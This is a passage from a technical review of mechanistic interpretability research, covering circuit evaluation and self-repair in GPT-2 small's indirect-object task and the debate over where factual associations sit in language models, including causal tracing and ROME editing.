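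- Faithfulness: the circuit does about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model respond alike to damage, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K.
- Minimality: every head v in the circuit matters in some situation, so for each v there is a K for which also removing v changes F a lot.

Completeness catches an error that faithfulness misses. Suppose a model has two heads that both write "Mary", and either is enough to produce the correct answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that head from both the circuit and the model, the model still answers correctly and the circuit does not.

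The 26 heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, compared with the model's logit difference of 3.56, so they reproduced 87% of it. The completeness results were mixed. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the circuit and the model mostly changed together. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, not far below the model's original logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test because Wang and colleagues found a K for which it had an effect, although for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

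"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers. This circuit was about as faithful as the full one but much less complete. Faithfulness alone would therefore have given no reason to include those ten heads.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only about 5%, because the backup heads began to copy the name instead, an effect researchers call self-repair.

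Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 to the logit difference, and the backups add 2.8 once the name movers are gone. Ablating the name movers then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Removing the backups while the name movers still work also changes little, so the backups wrongly appear irrelevant. Because the effect of removing a head depends on which other heads are still working, the definitions of completeness and minimality range over sets K.

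GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training, and Wang and colleagues suggested that this might have led the model to develop backups. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in language models trained without it (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). When they removed one attention layer, a later layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally push down the model's top prediction and do so less after an ablation, which partly offsets the ablation's effect.

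The negative name movers seem to contribute in a similar way. McDougall and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 lowers a token's logit when the token has appeared earlier in the text and the model is already predicting it. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. They estimated that this accounts for 39% of the self-repair on the indirect-object task. Much of the repair may therefore need no dedicated backup system, since ordinary heads would compensate just by responding to a changed input.

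One remedy is to measure a head's direct contribution to the logits in the intact model and report it alongside the effect of removing the head. Removing heads in groups also helps, if the researcher knows which heads to group.

### How the score depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined whether the 87% score is a property of the 26 heads or of the way Wang and colleagues measured them. They varied details of the ablation, such as what replaces a disabled part's output and whether the experiment disables whole components or single connections between them. Faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to these seemingly minor choices. Miller and colleagues concluded that a published score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation.

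On the indirect-object prompts, the same 26 heads could score differently depending on what replaces the disabled heads' outputs, without any of the scores being wrong. If the replacements are averages over sentences with three names, they still contain everything those sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then has to account only for which name gets the higher probability. If the replacements are zeros, the circuit may also have to supply the information that a name is due. If they come from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, they may raise the probability of "John", and the circuit has to counteract that.

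Whether a test keeps whole components or only selected connections can matter even more. A head sends its output to many later parts, and a circuit may include only a few of those connections. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested the same circuits in two ways on a copying task. The first kept only the selected connections. The second kept all outgoing connections from any component that had at least one selected connection, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A researcher who uses the second method can credit a circuit with accuracy that depends mostly on connections outside it.

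Automated search adds a further choice. Programs now rank every connection by its estimated importance and keep the top few per cent. Rai and colleagues scored the results with a normalised version of faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with every connection ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, though scores can go above 1 or below 0. On ordinary two-name prompts, three search methods each gave a circuit made of the 5% of GPT-2 small's connections that the method ranked highest. The circuit from a method that ablates each connection directly scored 0.94. The circuits from two faster methods, which estimate the same effects from gradients, scored 0.73 and 0.07. Absolute scores are not strictly comparable between methods, but a circuit that scores 0.07 clearly doesn't explain how the model does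 the task.

### The fewest heads that can change the answer

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried every combination of a limited number of heads instead of searching for a single best circuit. They studied GPT-2 small and five others with the same basic architecture, from Stanford's Mistral project, that differ from one another only in their seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate on the task.

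The researchers tested sets of heads with interchange interventions. Each test used a base prompt and a donor prompt that differ only in which name they repeat, so the correct answer is "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. The researchers ran the model on the base prompt but replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those heads' outputs at the last token of the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model ranks the donor's answer above the original one. For each model, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They called a set sufficient if swapping its outputs succeeded on more than 90% of the pairs.

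| Model | Best single head | Best two heads | Best three heads | Smallest sufficient set | Typical number of trials to certify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 | 72,728 |
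| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 | 656 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads, and each of the other models needs two. The limit of 14 heads did not exclude a smaller set. He and colleagues also tested each head alone and all 10,296 pairs among each model's 144 heads. They found no sufficient pair in GPT-2 small and exactly one in each of the other models.

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads. This supports Wang and colleagues' account, in which the output of these heads determines which name the name movers avoid. Changing that output should redirect the name movers and their backups together. Swapping a few name movers would leave the others using the original output, which may be why no set of three name movers was enough.

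Changing three heads is enough to reverse the choice of name, but this does not show that GPT-2 small does the task with three heads instead of 26. The swap happens only at the last token, after the duplicate-token and induction heads have acted at earlier positions, and the name movers must still turn the altered message into an answer.

The count also depends on the choice of 0.9 as the threshold. Any threshold from 0.48 to 0.90 gives three heads for GPT-2 small and two for each of the other models, so the difference is fairly robust. Above 0.90, the counts change quickly. At 0.95, GPT-2 small requires the best four of the 14 heads, seeds 49 and 343 require three, and the other seeds still require two. The count can also change during training. Between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, seed 21's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The score of its best pair went from 0.958 to about 0.94 and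 then to 0.963, so the count at a threshold of 0.95 rose from two to three and then returned to two. A shift of about two percentage points in one score was enough to change the count, which a reader who saw only the counts might mistake for a reorganisation of the model.

GPT-2 small differs from the other five models in its training data and in a detail of how it scales attention scores, so its third head may have nothing to do with the seed. The five retrained models are a fairer test of the seed's effect, and they look quite similar. In each, the sufficient pair has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. This would fit an S-inhibition head and a name mover, but the swaps don't show what either head reads or writes. Equally accurate models clearly differ in which heads carry the choice and, at 0.95, in how many heads carry it, but this does not establish that they use different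 algorithms.

### Why a close result costs more to certify

For most models and tasks, nobody can try every set of heads on every prompt, so researchers test a sample and need to know how large it should be. He et al. call a claim certified when the evidence from random trials passes a limit. They set the limit so that a false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing it, however long the experiment runs.

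Suppose the best set succeeds with probability p and the claim is that p exceeds τ. The information that an average trial provides against the claim's being false is

D = p log(p/τ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

and certification takes at least log(1/0.05)/D trials on average. When p is close to τ, D is roughly (p − τ)²/(2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive. For seed 21, with p = 0.963 and τ = 0.9, the minimum is about 106 trials. For GPT-2 small, where p is about 0.905, it is roughly 20,000. The numbers in the table are several times higher because a practical test does not know in advance which set is the best one and has to spread some of its trials over the others.

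The same difficulty arises in telling biased coins apart. It takes many more tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 90.5% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time than it does to distinguish 96% from 90%.

A researcher might test hundreds of candidate sets on the same 100 prompts and report the smallest one that scores above 0.9. Some sets will pass by luck, as some neurons do when a researcher scans hundreds of them for a concept. He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true score, so no set was sufficient. The procedure still reported one 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

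The researchers also ran the test on seven larger models from three families, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They searched for candidate sets of heads, then certified them on new prompts. Sets of three to seven heads were enough to switch the indirect object at the 0.9 threshold. These sizes are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. The researchers ruled out every smaller set only in the smallest of the seven models, so the minimum there is exactly three heads.

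### When the inputs change

The prompts so far have all been close variations on one sentence. Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. They wrote seven versions of the indirect-object task. Some change the order of the names or add a third person, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They ran an automated search on each version, kept the top 5% of connections and tested each resulting circuit on the other versions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored worse than the version's own circuit by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts.

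Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other version, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. They treat the pairs where neither worked as the best evidence for different mechanisms, because one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other. They tested seven pairs for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, and found one-way transfer in six and no transfer in the other.

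The double failure was between names and letters, and it also occurred in the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The failure also appears with the slower search method that ablates each connection directly, so it isn't limited to one way of ranking connections.

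Another row in the same results makes the case for two mechanisms less clear. The names in that comparison came in both orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". A search using only prompts that mention John first produced a circuit that scored 0.85 on the names in mixed order. It scored 0.77 on letters, nearly as high as the circuit found from letter prompts, although its own prompts contained no letters. It also beat the native circuits for prompts with three people, prompts with an extra clause, and prompts in the passive voice. Part of the apparent difference between versions may therefore come from the search finding poor circuits for some of them.

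Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can get a good faithfulness score whether it contains one mechanism or several. They mixed indirect-object prompts with prompts that repeat a list of names, a task suited to induction heads. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from the list task scored −0.47 on indirect objects, worse than with every connection ablated, and the indirect-object circuit scored only 0.24 on lists. A circuit from an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had joined the two. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each before looking for circuits. In GPT-2 small, this separated the two tasks completely without labels, but it was less reliable for subtle differences between versions of a task.

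### When circuits differ but the computation does not

A difference between two circuits may also be due to chance in the search that found them. To test this, Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. When a short sequence appeared for the second time, the models had to copy the token that had followed it the first time, which is roughly what an induction head does. The study used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and tested each on four bands of word frequency and one mixed condition. Running the search three times for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

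The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections. Yet connections found in only one frequency band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In all models except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Repeated searches within a single band found different connections too, so two circuits could differ without any difference in the inputs to explain it. Makou and colleagues call the false impression of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization".

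To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. This check makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing. However, that result covers only connections between whole components, so a head could still process rare words differently internally.

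### When the analysis changes

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven settings of the search for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, including the type of ablation, the score and the rule that determines a circuit's size. Every option came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits had most of their components in early layers and 44% in late layers, so two careful researchers could locate the same behaviour in opposite halves of the model.

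The 4% is hard to interpret because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. If a circuit of 10 lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%, even though the two are consistent. Mahale warns that differences in size distort several of the pooled results and repeats the comparison among circuits of equal size. There, 27% of pairs still pointed to different parts of the model, so size accounts for much of the disagreement but not all of it.

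Mahale also argues, in direct reply to Makou and colleagues, that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one computation. If they were, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on 60.3% of prompts, and chance would have produced about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. The smallest circuits, a third of the collection, were right on about half the prompts, which is what guessing between two names would give. They don't do the task, so we learn little about how the model does it by comparing them. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and kappa was still below 0.05 for them. But their few mistakes may depend on disturbances from the ablated parts of the model, so two circuits could compute the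 answer in the same way and still fail on different prompts.

### Do the three studies conflict?

| | Rai and colleagues | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Indirect objects and three others | Copying a sequence; a smaller study of subject–verb agreement | Indirect objects |
| Models | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What changes | The form of the prompt | How common the words are | The settings of the search |
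| Main test of function | Does a circuit work on another version? | Does a circuit work on other words? | Do two circuits get the same prompts right? |

The studies by Rai et al. and Makou et al. agree on their most similar tasks. In the first study's task of completing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs of versions transferred both ways, including the three in GPT-2 small. Both studies therefore suggest that a single mechanism handles this kind of copying. Replacing names with letters changes the prompt more than replacing common words with rare ones, so plausibly only the first change leads a model to use different parts.

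The other two studies' claims about function conflict if they are meant to cover circuits in general. But the Pythia circuits came from one search method with settings chosen to keep performance high, while Mahale's collection includes thousands that barely work. The tests also differ in strictness, since two circuits can both transfer well without making the same mistakes. Both studies' findings about structure indicate that one run of a search is not enough to show which connections a model needs.

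The connections in the indirect-object circuit are therefore less certain than the roles of its heads. Other work is consistent with this. According to Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm for this task stayed stable throughout training and across Pythia model sizes, while individual components changed. Franco and colleagues found that a name mover can receive different internal signals for different sentence templates and still perform the same role.

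Combining these methods could settle the question about names and letters more directly. A researcher could insert the outputs of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 from a prompt about Person X and Person Y into one about Mary and John. The prompts would need padding so that the people appear at the same token positions, because the S-inhibition heads pass on a position. If both versions use the same mechanism, outputs from a letter prompt that repeats the other person should switch the answer from "Mary" to "John" about as often as outputs from a name prompt do. If the letter outputs fail to switch the answer while swaps within each version succeed, the name movers probably receive different signals in the two versions, even if the same heads send them.

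## Facts and the middle layers of language models

Unlike in the indirect-object task, where the answer is already in the prompt, a model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" has to supply the answer from its weights, so one can ask where in the weights it comes from. The concept is a relation, such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle", and its proposed location is the MLP blocks in the middle layers. Most of the evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models with at most 6 billion parameters. Later work has mostly narrowed the original claim.

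### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching that uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses most of the information about what the sentence describes.
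3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but they put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

They repeat the third run for every token and layer. The effect of restoring a state is

effect = P(Seattle | noisy subject, one clean state) − P(Seattle | noisy subject)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for this prompt in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one state brought the probability back to 0.5, it would recover about 54% of the loss.

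Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Two groups of states had large effects when restored. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from those states. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which is "le" in this example because the model splits "Needle" in two. The best single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the average loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6.

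A restored state might work only because it identifies the Space Needle and leaves later layers to look up the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored a state while keeping the MLP outputs for the same token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they depend on MLP blocks further up, while states in higher layers kept most of their effect. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle MLP blocks look up properties of the subject and add them to the residual stream, and that attention in the higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

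### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

They then tested the account by changing facts. An MLP block ends with a matrix W, which turns the activations of the block's neurons into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. The neuron activations at the end of "The Space Needle" are a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, replaces W with

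Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the subject's key, averaged over short texts that end with the subject's name, and v\* is the new value. C summarises which keys are common in Wikipedia text, to help the edit avoid disturbing other memories. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key x, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀx.

As a toy example, suppose there are two neurons, W passes their activations on unchanged, and C can be ignored. The output (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). After the edit, the Space Needle gives (0, 1). The Eiffel Tower, with key (0, 1), still gives (0, 1). But the output for a third subject, with key (0.6, 0.8), changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's. A good edit therefore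 needs different subjects to have keys that overlap little.

To find the value v\*, the researchers search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it at the last subject token, while changing the completion of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 100% of the time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also succeeded on every original prompt, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not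 describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at many combinations of layer and token. It generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They made the natural inference that this agreement between two quite different methods was confirmation, and wrote that they understood "not only where factual associations are stored, but also how".

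### Where tracing points and where editing works

That agreement was between averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues asked whether it also holds for individual facts. For example, if the trace for a fact about the Space Needle peaks at layer 18, is layer 18 a better place to edit that fact than layer 6?

They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. For each fact and each of nine layers, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured success with a rewrite score:

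(P_after(new answer) − P_before(new answer)) / (1 − P_before(new answer))

A rewrite score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the new answer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

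These numbers make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so within most layers there was little variation to explain. But they found much the same with other measures of success, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

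One goal, making the model give the right answer when the subject was noisy, resembled causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing was most useful there, but it still explained only about 3% of the variation. At least in these models, a trace was a poor guide to which layer to change. The result for erasure matters in practice because developers may want to remove dangerous information from a model. Barez and colleagues include concept erasure and knowledge editing among the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability.

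### Storing, retrieving and overriding

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, but they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry information that the answer depends on, while a successful edit shows where new weights can override the answer. Neither directly shows which weights originally supplied "Seattle".

ROME is well suited to overriding because it searches for a vector v\* that leads later layers to output "Paris". The search does not depend on whether the block used to supply "Seattle", so the edit can work even if "Seattle" came from elsewhere in the network.

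Meng and colleagues' hypothesis is less damaged than their confirmation of it. They conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well, which predicts that edits will work across the middle layers regardless of where a particular fact is stored. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But many facts in GPT-J trace to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editors usually target, and this is harder to reconcile with the original hypothesis.

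### A patch through a normally inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain in more detail how an edit can succeed in a block that does not hold the fact. They start with patching along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, then patching from prompt A into prompt B along v gives

patched activation = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

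Suppose an MLP block has two neurons, and its output depends only on the second. The first neuron's activation is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, while the second neuron's is 0 for both. The block therefore contributes nothing to the choice between Paris and Rome. Patching from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), nevertheless changes the block's output. The projections onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), and the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron, which neither prompt normally does. Copying both neurons' activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

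The diagonal mixes a direction that separates the prompts but has no effect on the output with a dormant direction, which is normally inactive but could affect the output. Real MLP blocks allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP block's activations have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using an automated search for a direction that controls which of the two name positions the model picks. The table gives the fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the model now gives the wrong name the higher logit.

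| What the researchers patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

When the researchers remove the part of each direction that cannot influence the output, the MLP direction loses most of its effect but the residual-stream direction does not. The S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction and the name movers read from it, which independently supports the account of that circuit. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction cannot show what the trained weights do.

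In GPT-2 XL, researchers found directions in MLP activations that change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they kept only the part of each direction that affects the output. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as intervening along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

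This would explain why ROME works in so many layers even if they do not all store the fact. For Makelov and colleagues, the illusion is the conclusion that the fact was in the edited layer. They do not call the edits themselves illusory, because an edit is meant to change the model. Their closest comparison covers layers above the tracing peak, so an edit at layer 15 or 18 may still act on weights that helped to supply the original answer, but the edit's success is not evidence that it does.

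Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another reading, in which the MLP block contains two real signals that normally cancel out. They consider it less likely, because every MLP block between two communicating parts would then probably contain such a pair. On either reading, a claim about location based on a patch along one direction needs further checks, such as patching the whole component and removing the part of the direction that has no effect.

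### How the corruption changes the trace

If successful edits cannot confirm the location, the evidence for it depends more on the tracing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL using 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise to the subject, they replaced it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise had produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak with replacement, which was hardly visible.

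Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states unlike those that occurred in training. Their evidence is from the indirect-object task, where the name-mover heads normally place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing a name switches the roles of the two names but preserves the attention pattern. Adding noise makes the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, and restoring the S-inhibition heads only partly reverses this.

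The two experiments may also give different results simply because they remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so replacing one with the other leaves much of the information in place and tests mainly what distinguishes them. Noise also removes the information that they are landmarks. The results could therefore differ even if neither experiment disrupted the model in an unnatural way. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak under noise is false, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

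Researchers often restore several adjacent MLP blocks at once because single blocks have small effects, and this choice also affected the result. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The larger effect is not necessarily an error, since blocks may work together, but the result then applies to the whole window.

The apparent importance of the last subject token depended on the measure of success. Under replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the effects at the last subject token totaled 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise and the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total. The claim about the last subject token is therefore also less secure than the original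 averages suggested.

### Recall as a sequence of steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves between tokens. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, in a window of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J.

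Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention in earlier layers to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. In "Beats Music is owned by", the last token therefore seems to receive information about ownership before it receives information about Beats Music.

To see what information the model has at the subject by then, Geva and colleagues passed the activation at the last subject token through the model's final output step, which turns an intermediate vector into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of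 the subject's initial token embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

The experiments suggest three steps:

1. Early MLP blocks enrich the last subject token with many associations.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in upper layers extract the answer that fits the relation.

Geva and colleagues found the third step, extraction by attention heads, in about 70% of predictions. The heads that perform it often encode links between subjects and answers in their own weights. Part of the information that produces "Apple" may therefore be in early MLP blocks and part in attention heads many layers later, in which case no single layer stores the whole fact.

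This account agrees with Meng and colleagues that MLP blocks add information at the subject and that attention later carries it to the end, but it gives more weight to the lower MLP blocks and treats attention as more than a copying device. Its measure of enrichment is rough. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model clearly has related words available at that point, but it is less clear that it has facts about Sukarno.

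### Facts or patterns of words

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) take this doubt much further. They mainly dispute a proposal by Dai and colleagues that two to five MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons, can hold a fact. Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search for these neurons to grammar in BERT, and found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those".

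A method that supposedly finds knowledge also finds neurons that distinguish singular from plural. This weakens the argument that the method's success reveals a special store of facts. It does not refute the claim about facts, since a network could handle both facts and grammatical number in its MLP neurons. The effects were also small. Suppressing the neurons shifted word probabilities but had limited influence on which word was more likely.

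Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits have the consequences that a change of belief should have. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit about who treats a toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". The editing method ROME failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yao and colleagues in which edits carried over to paraphrases about 90% of the time but to further consequences only about 50% of the time. One such edit changed a person's university from Trinity College to Harvard, and the test was whether the model then gave Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied.

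Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge. The failures are evidence against saying that an edited model has learned that the Space Needle is in Paris, but they are weaker evidence about how the original model worked. Meng and colleagues had already reported that a statement and its reversed form need separate edits. If an unedited model also learns the two directions separately, an edit that changes only one of them matches how the model learned them, and the mistake was to describe either one as the whole fact. A narrower label, such as "Seattle as the continuation of a sentence about where the Space Needle is", fits the evidence better.

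### From GPT models to other architectures

Most of these studies use GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have similar but not identical architectures. In GPT-2 XL, the input to each MLP block includes the output of the attention heads in the same layer, while GPT-J runs the two in parallel. The order of steps that Geva and colleagues describe appeared in both models, so it does not depend on this difference. The exact layer is much less consistent. Even within GPT-J, different facts trace to different layers, so there is no single layer for facts in that model, let alone one shared by all models.

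*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares a wider range of models. It finds that early MLP blocks play a key role in factual recall in GPT-type models, as in the older studies, but that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention than on MLP blocks. This counts against a general claim that language models keep facts in their MLP blocks. The comparison relies on corrupting the input, though, so it would be more convincing if the difference also appeared with several kinds of corruption and measures of success.

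Evidence that an edit works in a new model does not fill this gap. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, using ROME on GPT-2 XL and, in a smaller experiment, on Llama-2-7b. It applies the edit at a software toolkit's default layer, without causal tracing. This is reasonable if the aim is to change an output, and it fits the finding that editing at a good fixed layer works better than using a trace to choose the layer for each fact, but it cannot show where Llama-2-7b held the original judgement.

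Edits could still help to test causal tracing, because the researcher knows where the new association was inserted. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) builds on the fact that a ROME update adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector, which may reveal which layer someone edited. A researcher could insert the same false fact at layer 5 in one copy of a model and at layer 20 in another, then run causal tracing on both. If the peak did not move with the edit, a peak for an ordinary fact would be weak evidence of which weights produced it.

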